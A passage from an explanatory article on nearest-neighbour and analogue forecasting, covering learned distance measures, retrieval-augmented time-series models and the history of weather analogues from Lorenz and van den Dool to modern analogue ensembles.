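The neighbours did not improve the forecast when they had equal or reciprocal weights, and cross-validation would have dropped them from the model. With the estimated exponent, they influenced the forecast more than each point's own past did. This is partly because Liu and colleagues scaled the distances to run from 1 to 2. Reciprocal weights (a = 1) are then close to equal, since even the farthest neighbour has at least half the weight of the nearest. With a = 12.4, a neighbour at distance 1.5 has only about 2 per cent of the weight of one at 1.1.

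The estimated weights were still well short of the nearest-neighbour limit. On a scale where 0 means a single neighbour and 1 means equal weights, the effective number of neighbours was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. The 5.6 per cent gain comes from one site and ten dates, although the model beat the equal-weight version on nine of those dates.

Liu and colleagues simulated forecasts that used an exponent of a = 1 when the true value was 3 or 5. The forecast error rose by about 1 per cent or less where neighbours had little influence on the outcome, and by 11 to 34 per cent where neighbours had most of the influence. In the example Liu and colleagues calculated, an exponent that was too small did more harm than one that was too large.

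### Donors from other series

A series with only a dozen observations has almost no past windows to search, but the forecaster can search other series for matches. Kang, Spiliotis and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Déjà vu* on 3,830 yearly, quarterly and monthly series from the M1 and M3 competitions. They searched for matches among 95,000 series from the M4 competition.

Their method removes any seasonal pattern, smooths the series and divides it by its last value. It then finds the K donors with the most similar histories, takes the median of their subsequent values at each step, and restores the scale and seasonal pattern. The median did slightly better than either a plain or a similarity-weighted mean. They measured error with MASE, which divides the average absolute error by that of a simple benchmark on past data. The benchmark usually repeats the value from the same season a year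 earlier.

| K | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASE | 1.659 | 1.484 | 1.446 | 1.414 | 1.413 | 1.411 | 1.416 |

Going from one donor to 500 cut the error by 15 per cent, but most of that gain came from the first ten. Any K from 50 to 1,000 gave practically the same accuracy. The distance formula also made little difference. The table uses dynamic time warping, which can stretch or compress parts of a series to line up its peaks. At K = 500, the error was only 0.7 per cent lower than with Euclidean distance.

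Seasonal adjustment and smoothing had a much larger effect. They lowered the error at K = 500 by 19 per cent for monthly series and 17 per cent for quarterly series, but by less than 2 per cent for yearly series. Without seasonal adjustment, two products with the same growth but different peak seasons would look dissimilar.

Kang and colleagues compared the similarity method with four statistical benchmarks, including exponential smoothing and Theta, the winner of the M3 competition. The similarity method did best on yearly series, significantly so when the series were short. On quarterly series only Theta was better on average, and on monthly series the similarity method tied with exponential smoothing. A simple average of the similarity and exponential-smoothing forecasts did best overall, which agrees with Dudek and Pełka's results. Searching for neighbours only within each target's own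 past gave very poor forecasts.

These results predate most of today's neural forecasters. They may also overstate the method's accuracy. M4 is a much newer collection than M1 or M3, so many donors' outcomes probably date from after the period being forecast, and a forecaster at the time could not have known them.

### Why long windows can behave like a few covariates

Neighbours found with windows of 512 time steps were still useful, even though each window has hundreds of covariates. This is mainly because successive values of most series are strongly correlated. An hour's temperature is close to the previous hour's, so recording both adds little to a comparison of two days.

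The effect on distance concentration is easy to calculate for normally distributed values with equal variance. Let n be the length of the window and ρᵢⱼ the correlation between its ith and jth values. The squared distance between two unrelated windows then varies, relative to its mean, as much as it would with

n² / Σᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ²

independent covariates. If the values are uncorrelated, the double sum is n and the formula gives n. If they are all perfectly correlated, the sum is n² and the formula gives one.

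Suppose the correlation between two values in a window is r raised to the number of steps between them. A window of 512 values is then equivalent to about 54 independent covariates if r = 0.9, and to about 6 if r = 0.99. With r = 0.99, the standard deviation of the squared distance is 59 per cent of its mean, compared with 6 per cent for 512 independent values.

This preserves contrast, but the window may still lack the right information. Two windows may match closely over three weeks but differ in the last few hours, which could matter most for the next day. Real series also differ in complexity. Gao and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of six long-horizon datasets, and Electricity had the highest. Nearest-neighbour forecasting also did worst relative to MOMENT on Electricity, which is consistent with the theory, although one dataset can't establish the link.

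### Copying the best match

Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, found a more direct link between dimension and accuracy. Context parroting is nearest-neighbour regression with K = 1 on a single series. It takes the last few values, finds the earlier stretch closest to them in Euclidean distance, and copies what followed. If the copy reaches the end of the record, copying restarts from where it began.

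They compared parroting with six pre-trained models on 135 simulated chaotic systems. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, so even an excellent match eventually diverges from the target. Each forecast was based on 512 past values of one variable and covered the next 300. Parroting had lower errors than all six models, which included Chronos, TimesFM-2.0 and Moirai-2.0, and needed about a millionth of the computation that Chronos did. The forecasts from several of the models soon flattened out towards the mean.

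Chronos did better than parroting on shorter records. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that this was because Chronos could continue a local trend when there was no good match to copy. Parroting kept improving with longer records, while Chronos could use at most 512 values.

How quickly forecasts improved with more data depended on the system. If the states a system visits form a set of dimension s, the distance to the best match among L past values shrinks roughly as L^(−1/s), and so does the error one step ahead. The proofs for nearest-neighbour regression have the same exponent. Halving the error takes about four times as much data when s = 2 and eight times as much when s = 3. Across the simulated systems, the observed rates had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the predicted ones.

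The number of values matched, which is the number of covariates, made little difference. A theorem by Floris Takens explains why. Under general conditions, enough past values of one variable identify the state of the whole system, including its unmeasured variables. Further past values describe the same state, so adding them as covariates doesn't increase the dimension of the data.

The results were more mixed on data from outside this collection. The table gives the mean absolute error over 50 steps for parroting and for the best of the six pre-trained models.

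| Data | Parroting | Best pre-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiograms | 0.624 | 0.684 (Moirai-2.0) |
| Electronic circuits | 0.083 | 0.111 (Chronos) |
| Turbulent flow (simulated) | 0.403 | 0.382 (Moirai-2.0) |
| Coupled oscillators (simulated) | 0.004 | 0.004 (Moirai-2.0) |

On electrocardiograms, parroting ranked first by absolute error but third by squared error. This might be because a copied heartbeat that is slightly early or late produces large errors around the peak, and squaring gives large errors more weight.

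Noise probably explains why K = 1 works for parroting but was the worst choice for Kang and colleagues. The simulated systems follow exact equations, so a single close match contains no noise for averaging to remove. Business and economic series are short and noisy, and a forecast from a single donor includes all of that donor's noise. Parroting also assumes that the system's behaviour doesn't change over time. Zhang and Gilpin propose it as a baseline that better models should beat, not as a replacement for them.

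### Learning which covariates count

In all these tests, the forecaster fixed the distance formula or picked it from a short list. None of the formulas could tell a relevant covariate from an irrelevant one. The main practical remedy is to let past outcomes determine how much each covariate counts. In the simplest version, the squared distance becomes

Σⱼ aⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢⱼ)²

where the sum runs over the covariates. The forecaster looks for the non-negative weights aⱼ that give the smallest errors when each past case is forecast from the others. A weight of zero removes a covariate altogether.

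Small changes in these weights can affect the forecast. In the earlier example of three houses, standardising the covariates made house c the nearest to a, at a distance of 2.01 against 2.13 for b. Raising the weight on floor area by a little over 12 per cent makes b the nearest, and the forecast rises from 390,000 to 520,000. Testing both weightings on past sales could show which is better.

The drawback is that 100 covariates need 100 weights. With few past cases, some weights will fit chance patterns in the data, and the learned distance may give worse forecasts than an unweighted one.

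A random forest learns a distance of a different kind. Each of its decision trees splits the past cases repeatedly, at each step choosing a covariate and a cut-off that separate high outcomes from low ones. The final groups are called leaves, and a tree's forecast is the average outcome in the target's leaf. The forest averages over many trees, so its forecast is also a weighted average of past outcomes:

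wᵢ(x) = (1/B) Σ_b [1 / (size of the target's leaf in tree b), if case i is in that leaf, and otherwise 0]

where B is the number of trees. If a case shares the target's leaf in 60 of 100 trees, and each of those leaves holds five cases, its weight is 0.6 × 1/5 = 0.12. The trees rarely split on an irrelevant covariate, so two cases can differ greatly on it and still share most leaves. On a covariate that strongly affects the outcome, even a small difference may separate them. The forest thus adapts its neighbourhoods to the outcome, but the weights are non-negative and sum to one, so it still can't forecast a value outside the past range.

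Neural networks can learn more flexible distances. ModernNCA, a 2024 method for data in tables, converts each row into a list of numbers and averages the rows' outcomes, giving more weight to rows whose lists are closer to the target's. Training adjusts the conversion so that these averages predict the recorded outcomes well. TabR, from 2023, also uses a learned conversion to find similar rows, but adjusts each neighbour's contribution for how it differs from the target. A further network then produces the forecast, which need not be an average of the neighbours' outcomes. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Retrieval Augmented Time Series Forecasting* that models of this kind have outperformed traditional neural networks for tables.

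### Retrieval for time series

RAFT, a retrieval method for time series by Han and colleagues, applies similarity weighting to a fixed number of neighbours. It compares the latest window with every earlier window of the same series, keeps those with the highest correlations, and takes a weighted average of what followed them. The weights are proportional to exp(s/0.1), where s is the correlation, so a window with a correlation of 0.9 gets about 2.7 times the weight of one with 0.8.

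RAFT still uses a fixed distance and learns only how to use the search result. It first subtracts the last value of each window, then combines the retrieved average with the latest window in a linear formula, and finally adds back the target's last value. The forecast can therefore follow a trend beyond past levels. RAFT also repeats the search on averages of two and four time steps to catch slower patterns. On ten datasets, it beat nine other models in 86 per cent of comparisons on average. The win rate doesn't measure how large the gains were, and none of the nine models was pre-trained.

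Adding retrieval to a pre-trained model is harder. *ECHO* (2026) points out that several methods need access to the model's internal calculations, which a commercial provider may not allow. Putting the retrieved examples in the model's input works with any model, but the gain depends on how well the model can use them.

Choi, Park and Cho (2026), in *Which Histories Matter for Time Series Forecasting?*, learned the distance measure from data. Dudek had checked whether days with similar load curves were followed by similar days. Choi and colleagues instead used past windows with known futures to train a network to rank other windows by how similar their futures were. When making a new forecast, the network uses only the past. The method collects up to 100 candidates by correlation and up to 100 by learned similarity, ranks them all, and keeps the best ten.

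They tested the learned ranking on six datasets at four horizons each, measuring the average squared difference between each selected neighbour's future and the target's. The learned ranking beat plain correlation in 23 of the 24 tests and lowered this measure by 26.7 per cent on average. The gains were very uneven. The measure fell by 63 per cent for Weather at 96 steps but by only 3 per cent for exchange rates at 192 steps.

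Better neighbours do not guarantee a better average, however. If eⱼ is the error of neighbour j's outcome as a forecast, and ē is the mean of the K errors, then

ē² = (1/K) Σ eⱼ² − (1/K) Σ (eⱼ − ē)²

Choi and colleagues' network learns to reduce the first term on the right. The second term measures how much the neighbours disagree, and for a given first term, more disagreement makes their average more accurate. Suppose two neighbours miss by +3 and −3. Their average squared error is 9, but their mean is exactly right. If both miss by +2 instead, each is closer to the target and their average squared error falls to 4, but their mean is worse because it also misses by 2. Synthetic control uses the same kind of cancellation when it combines distant donors on opposite sides of the target.

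Choi and colleagues also measured how much retrieval improves forecasts that are already good. They took five existing models and moved each forecast part of the way towards the average of the ten retrieved futures:

model forecast + β × (retrieved average − model forecast)

β was chosen between 0 and 0.2 using validation data, separately for each model, dataset and horizon. Of the 120 combinations, 79 improved, 15 stayed the same and 26 got worse. Mean squared error fell by 1.41 per cent on average, with a median improvement of 0.46 per cent. DLinear, a simple linear model, improved most, by 3.29 per cent. PatchTST, a more complex neural network, got slightly worse on average, probably because it had already learned most of what the neighbours could add.

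On ETTh1, the learned distance found neighbours that were 26 to 35 per cent better than those found by correlation, yet adding them made 14 of the 20 forecasts worse. Across all 120 combinations, 26 got worse when β was set by validation, compared with 41 when it was fixed at 0.1. Validation set β to the highest value allowed in 59 of the 120, so some forecasts might have improved more if the neighbours had a larger share.

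## Weather analogues in practice

Meteorologists call a past state of the atmosphere that closely resembles the present one an analogue. If today's weather matched that of some day in 1962, forecasters could use the weather that followed in 1962 as their forecast, without having to solve the equations of motion. The number of covariates makes this difficult, because a full description of the atmosphere includes pressure, wind, temperature and humidity at many heights over the whole globe.

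### Lorenz's search

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz searched five years of twice-daily records of the Northern Hemisphere, around 3,650 cases, for analogues. Each case consisted of the heights at which air pressure equalled 200, 500 and 850 millibars at about 1,000 points, giving around 3,000 covariates. Lorenz compared states from similar times of year in different years and found "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones", as quoted in *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances* (Platzer, Yiou and colleagues, 2021).

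Lorenz mainly wanted to know how far ahead anyone could predict the weather. *An Analytic Study of the Predictability*, a 1972 thesis that Lorenz supervised, explains the reasoning. One of two similar states of the atmosphere can be treated as the other plus an error, so how fast they diverge shows how quickly a forecast with that initial error would go wrong. Computer models of the time could answer the same question, but they represented only the larger motions explicitly and might have misjudged the influence of the smaller ones.

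The differences between Lorenz's closest pairs took about eight days to double. Small errors should grow faster than this, because growth slows as two states approach the difference E_max between states picked at random. Lorenz assumed that the difference E follows

dE/dt = aE(1 − E/E_max)

and estimated that very small errors would double in about 2.5 days. At that rate, an initial error of 1 per cent of E_max takes about 17 days to reach half of E_max. The two doubling times also imply that the closest pairs were still roughly two-thirds as far apart as random states. The figure of 2.5 days is therefore an extrapolation far below any difference that Lorenz observed, and it depends on the assumed formula.

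### How long a record would have to be

Huug van den Dool calculated in 1994 that it would take about 10³⁰ years of records to find two flow patterns that agree to within observational error over an area as large as the Northern Hemisphere.

The calculation treats the atmosphere as having D independent degrees of freedom, meaning separate ways in which its state can vary. It assumes that the difference between two unrelated states is normally distributed, and it asks for a 95 per cent chance of at least one match. Let α be the chance that two unrelated states agree closely enough on one degree of freedom. They agree on all of them with probability α^D, so the number of independent past states needed is about

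L ≈ −ln(0.05) / α^D ≈ 3 / α^D

Suppose a match must lie within a tenth of a standard deviation on each degree of freedom, which makes α about 0.056. Three degrees of freedom then require about 17,000 past states, ten require 9 × 10¹² and 25 require 5 × 10³¹. If differences can be five times as large, 25 degrees of freedom still require 3 × 10¹⁴ past states. The number of years needed therefore depends heavily on the assumptions, but under any plausible choice, a record of about a century is too short to expect a hemispheric match. Catherine Nicolis showed in 1998 that some targets are much harder to match than others, so an average waiting time can mislead.

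A forecaster can instead look for matches over a smaller area or in a simpler description of the weather. According to the American Meteorological Society's Glossary of Meteorology, close matches are unlikely unless the search covers a single variable within a radius of about 1,000 km, or the description has at most three degrees of freedom. Van den Dool tested the small-area approach in 1989 with 3,000 winter forecasts of the height of the 500-millibar surface at a point over West Virginia, each 12 hours ahead. An analogue had to be within about 40 metres of the target to beat a forecast of no change, and a 15-year archive nearly always contained one that close. Averaging the five best analogues gave a typical error of 52 metres over the eastern United States, and the forecast departures from normal had a correlation of 0.95 with the observed ones.

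This works only for short forecasts, because weather from outside the area soon moves in. For longer ones, forecasters have had to accept mediocre matches. *Automated Long Range (Analog) Forecast Model* (McConathy, 1974) describes a US Navy system that selected 40 matches from 28 years of data and averaged the best ten. Beyond two days ahead, the system did better than a forecast of no change, but such a forecast is easy to beat at that range.

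### Constructed analogues

Van den Dool also proposed building a match instead of waiting for one. A constructed analogue is a combination of past states, weighted to resemble the present state as closely as possible. The forecaster then applies the same weights to what followed each past state. The procedure resembles synthetic control, except that the weights may be negative and need not sum to one.

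In *Constructed Analogue Prediction of the East Central Tropical Pacific SST* (1997), van den Dool used the method to forecast El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. The covariates were five principal components of global sea-surface temperature in each of four successive three-month periods, 20 numbers in all. The donors were 40 past years, with weights fitted by least squares. Sixteen of the weights were negative. On the scale of the published table, the largest weight in absolute value was −20, for 1973, and the largest positive weight was +14, for 1990.

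A negative weight uses the opposite of a past year as evidence. The Pacific had been warm in late 1972 and turned cold during 1973, so giving that year a negative weight made it evidence that cold water would turn warm. This makes sense if the ocean responds to opposite departures from normal in opposite ways. The weights don't need to sum to one because each pattern is a departure from the average. If all the weights were zero, the forecast would be an average year.

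With 40 weights and only 20 numbers to match, many sets of weights generally fit exactly, so the forecaster needs a rule for choosing among them. One natural rule, to take the set with the smallest sum of squares, turns the method into something familiar. Let X be a table with one row of covariates for each past year, and y the list of outcomes. The weights are then X(XᵀX)⁻¹x, and the forecast is

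xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

which is exactly the forecast of an ordinary linear regression of y on the covariates. A constructed analogue of this kind can therefore extrapolate beyond anything in the record, unlike an average with non-negative weights, but only along a straight line.

Constructed analogues clearly beat natural ones at estimating surface weather across the United States from pressure patterns at the same moment. This is easier than forecasting because the weather has no time to diverge from the analogue. Van den Dool expected the advantage to carry over to real forecasts if adding patterns together didn't violate the physics too badly, and reported that the El Niño forecasts were competitive with those of other statistical and physical models of the 1990s. The 1997 forecast was for a peak about 1.1°C above normal at the end of the year. The ocean had nearly reached that level by May, and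 the event peaked at about 2.4°C, one of the strongest on record. One miss is little evidence about average accuracy, but it shows that a method can be free to extrapolate and still forecast too little warming.

### The distances of the K best analogues

Most users now average a few dozen analogues, so the distance to the best match is no longer enough to judge a search. Platzer and colleagues derived the probability distribution of the distance to each of the K best matches.

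They start from the number of past states within a distance r of the target. In a long record of a chaotic system, this number follows a Poisson distribution with mean Lrᵈ, where L is the number of independent past states and d is the intrinsic dimension near the target. Distance is measured on a scale where a radius of one would take in the whole archive. The kth analogue lies between r and a slightly larger radius if k − 1 states fall inside r and one falls in the thin shell beyond it. Multiplying these two probabilities gives the distribution, whose mean and relative spread are approximately

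mean of rₖ ≈ (k/L)^(1/d), standard deviation of rₖ / mean of rₖ ≈ 1/(d√k)

The mean scales in the same way as other nearest-neighbour distances. The second formula shows that each distance also becomes more predictable as the dimension increases. The table gives the theoretical results for an archive of 10,000 states.

| Dimension | Mean distance to 25th analogue | 25th distance divided by nearest | Relative spread of 25th distance |
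|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 5.6 | 10% |
| 6 | 0.37 | 1.8 | 3.3% |
| 13 | 0.63 | 1.3 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 0.94 | 1.04 | 0.2% |

The distances become nearly equal because, in 100 dimensions, increasing a ball's radius by 4 per cent multiplies its volume by about 50, so a tiny increase in distance takes in dozens more analogues. In low dimensions, taking in that many more requires a much larger increase in distance.

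The choice of K matters even when forecasters weight analogues by similarity. Some set the bandwidth to the median distance of the K analogues. This median grows as K^(1/d), where d is the dimension of the system, so in a two-dimensional system, raising K from 10 to 40 doubles the bandwidth.

Platzer and colleagues tested the theory on five years of hourly winds at 8,190 points off the coast of Brittany. Consecutive hours are nearly identical, so they excluded analogues within a day and a half of the target and kept only one from any run of neighbouring hours. Two wind components at each point gave over 16,000 covariates, but the estimated dimension averaged about 13 and mostly lay between 7 and 19. The distances to the best few analogues were so similar that it was hard to tell which was best. Their distribution agreed fairly well with the theory, though the more distant analogues varied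 less than predicted, probably because the archive was too small. Because weather persists, five years of hourly data contain only about 1,500 to 3,000 independent states.

The formula for the mean also shows how far to compress the covariates. If the Kth analogue must on average lie within a distance ε, then (K/L)^(1/d) must be at most ε, so the largest permissible dimension is

d_max(K) = log(L/K) / log(1/ε) = d_max(1) × (1 − log K / log L)

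If a single analogue from an archive of 10,000 states is close enough at up to ten dimensions, a forecaster who wants 25 equally close analogues has to reduce the data to six dimensions or find an archive of 250,000 states. Platzer and colleagues found satisfactory agreement when they varied the number of principal components of the Brittany winds. The rule ensures only that analogues are close on the components that remain. If the discarded components affect the outcome, the forecast may get worse as the distances shrink.

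Even a perfect match on the recorded covariates would not give a perfect forecast. Platzer and Chapron (2025), in *The Effects of Unresolved Scales on Analogue Forecasting Ensembles*, separated the two sources of error with a simulated system of three large-scale variables, in which random noise stands for small-scale motions that nobody observes. They compared three sets of 50 forecasts:

- ordinary analogues, which start near the target and have their own noise
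- forecasts that start exactly at the target but have different noise
- forecasts that start at the analogues' positions but have the target's own noise

The archive was equivalent to 60 years of weather. At a range equivalent to seven or eight hours, forecasts from ordinary analogues had nearly the same spread as those from an exact match, so a longer archive could have improved them little. At very short range the analogue forecasts were too spread out, because analogues start some distance from the target while exact matches have had no time to diverge. The effect of this initial distance varied between targets and was greatest where past states were sparse. It should be greater in the real atmosphere because there are far more than three large-scale variables.

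### The analogue ensemble

The most successful use of analogues for local forecasts is the analogue ensemble, which Luca Delle Monache and colleagues presented in 2013 and which does not need a hemispheric search. An ordinary weather model first makes a forecast for one site. The forecaster then finds similar past forecasts by the same model and collects what was observed at the site each time. These observations are the new forecast. Their average corrects the model's systematic errors, and their spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is. For example, if the model tends to predict too little wind when a front arrives from the west, the wind speeds observed after similar forecasts will be higher than the model's figure.

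The distance between the current forecast, F, for time t and a past forecast, A, for time t′ is

Σᵢ (wᵢ/σᵢ) √( Σⱼ (F_{i,t+j} − A_{i,t′+j})² )

The outer sum runs over a few covariates, such as wind speed, wind direction and temperature. Each has a weight wᵢ, and dividing by its standard deviation σᵢ removes the units. The inner sum covers a short window around the forecast time, usually one step on either side, so that rising wind doesn't match falling wind. Forecasters can choose the weights by testing many combinations on past forecasts and keeping the one with the smallest error.

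Delle Monache and colleagues tested the method on wind speed and temperature up to 48 hours ahead at 550 US weather stations, with only 12 to 15 months of past forecasts. It was as good as or better than a statistical correction of the same model, and was competitive with a corrected set of 21 separate model runs, which takes far more computing. Such a short archive is enough because there are so few covariates. With 450 past forecasts and 20 analogues, Platzer and colleagues' formula gives a distance to the 20th analogue of 0.35 in three dimensions but 0.79 in thirteen. The weather model handles the hard part, which is predicting how the rest of the atmosphere will affect the site.

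The Hong Kong Observatory divides the task in the same way to forecast daily rainfall up to nine days ahead, but with many more covariates. *Analogue Forecast System for Daily Precipitation Prediction Using Autoencoder Feature Extraction* (Tsoi, Kwok and colleagues, 2025) describes a new version that compares 60 weather maps of East Asia with those of days since 1979. The maps cover ten quantities, such as humidity and wind, at six heights. Points near Hong Kong get the most weight, which halves about seven degrees away. An autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress data and then reconstruct it, reduces each map to a short list of numbers. The system searches only days within two months of the target's time of year.

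Because the autoencoder is trained only to reproduce maps, a second step sets how much each map should count in predicting rain. Each run of this step tries 5,000 combinations of the 60 weights and keeps the one whose best analogues have rainfall closest to that of the target days. Relative humidity at 850 hectopascals, about 1.5 km up, received a weight of 0.987, while geopotential height near the ground received 0.001.

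The forecast is a weighted average of rainfall on the 25 best analogues. Each weight is proportional to the inverse of the squared difference between the maps, multiplied by the square of the ratio between the rain class's frequency among the analogues and its frequency on all days. If heavy rain occurs on 8 per cent of all days but 16 per cent of the analogues, the heavy-rain analogues count four times as much as they would on map similarity alone. Analogues whose rain class is less common among the analogues than on all days get no weight. This counteracts the tendency of an average to turn a few very wet days and many dry ones into moderate rain.

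Tsoi and colleagues report that the new system consistently outperformed the Observatory's previous analogue system from May 2019 to April 2022, especially for heavy rain. But they chose the map weights using data from 2017 to 2020, which includes 20 of the 36 test months, so the improvement may be smaller on new data.

### Learned distances for longer forecasts

Forecasts a month or more ahead can't rely on a weather model in the same way, because errors in the starting state have grown too large by then. Landsberg, Newman and Barnes (2025), in *AI-Informed Model-Analogs*, return to searching the globe, with two changes that address van den Dool's objection. They take their donors from 19 runs of a climate model from 1850 to 2100, which total nearly 4,800 simulated years, and they learn where on the globe a match matters.

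The learned part is a map of weights, one for each grid point, with an average of one. During training, a neural network takes two simulated states, multiplies both by the weights and calculates their mean squared difference. It scales this number by a non-negative factor to predict how different the two states' outcomes in the forecast region will be. Training changes the weights until states that are close by this weighted measure have similar outcomes. The forecast is a plain average of the K nearest donors' outcomes, or a majority vote if the outcome is a category.

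For summer temperatures in the US Midwest one month ahead, the learned weights were high over the central United States, in a band across the northern mid-latitudes and around Indonesia. Forecasts were generally most accurate at K = 50. The researchers measured skill as the proportion by which a method reduces the error of climatology, a forecast of the normal value for the time of year. The learned weights raised skill, calculated from absolute error, by 17 per cent on simulated data and 51 per cent on real weather since 1940, compared with baselines that included weighting the whole globe equally and matching only the Midwest.

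These percentages make the gain look larger than it is. If a baseline had 4 per cent less error than climatology and the learned weights had 6 per cent less, skill would rise by half while the error fell by only about 2 per cent. Landsberg and colleagues call the improvement modest. It was greater when the forecast was for extreme temperatures, and a forecaster can tell in advance when that is the case.

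*Multi-Year-to-Decadal Temperature Prediction using a Machine Learning Model-Analog Framework* (2025) applies learned weights to forecasts years ahead. It requires donors to resemble the target over the preceding two years as well, to exclude states that look alike by chance but are heading in different directions. This requirement helped matching on the forecast region alone more than it helped matching with learned weights, perhaps because the learned weights had already excluded many of the accidental matches.

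Other researchers compare weather states by their embeddings. *Toward a Scientific Discovery Engine for Weather and Climate Data* (2026) describes a search tool that retrieves tropical cyclones using DINOv3, a general-purpose image network. States with similar embeddings may not lead to similar weather, because the network wasn't trained on the weather that followed. The tool therefore links each match to the original data so that a meteorologist can check it.

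### Analogues and current weather models

Forecasters largely stopped using analogues for everyday forecasts once computers could solve the equations of motion. The neural networks that now compete with models based on those equations don't search for past matches either. *Swift* (2025) learns the probability distribution of the next state given the present one from four decades of data. ASTRA, the model in *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (2026), learns to predict the change over the next six hours. It describes the atmosphere with about 78 million numbers (75 variables at more than a million points), but its training data cover only about 15,000 days.

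By van den Dool's reasoning, no day in that archive closely matches any other. The networks can still learn from it because air flows over a mountain range or around a low-pressure system in much the same way whatever is happening on the other side of the world. Each day therefore contains thousands of partial examples, which a network can recombine for a global state that has never occurred. Nearest-neighbour regression on the full state can't do this because it uses or discards each day as a whole.

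Analogues are more competitive at longer ranges. Landsberg and colleagues cite studies, from the tropics to the far north, in which analogues rivalled global climate models with a small fraction of the computation. They also note that neural networks now match physical models in forecasting some large-scale patterns weeks ahead. Neither set of results compares analogues with the newest neural networks on the same task.

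The tropical Pacific illustrates what still limits analogues at these ranges. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case*, a US government blog post, followed six past cases that resembled the current El Niño conditions and found that they later diverged widely. It attributes this to the small number of candidates, the relevant information that any matching rule leaves out, and the growth of small differences. A learned distance can help with the omitted information, and simulated donors can help with the shortage of candidates if the climate model behaves like the real ocean.

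Some recent systems combine a neural network with analogues. *Efficient Analog-Initialized Latent Transport for Spatially Coherent Probabilistic Downscaling* (2026) adds kilometre-scale detail to a coarse global forecast. It finds the 64 most similar dates in an archive of 1,000, draws 20 of them at random and takes from each the fine detail that the global model had missed. A neural network then adapts the detail from each date to the present forecast. Every step after the draw is deterministic, so the 20 results differ only because they start from different analogues.
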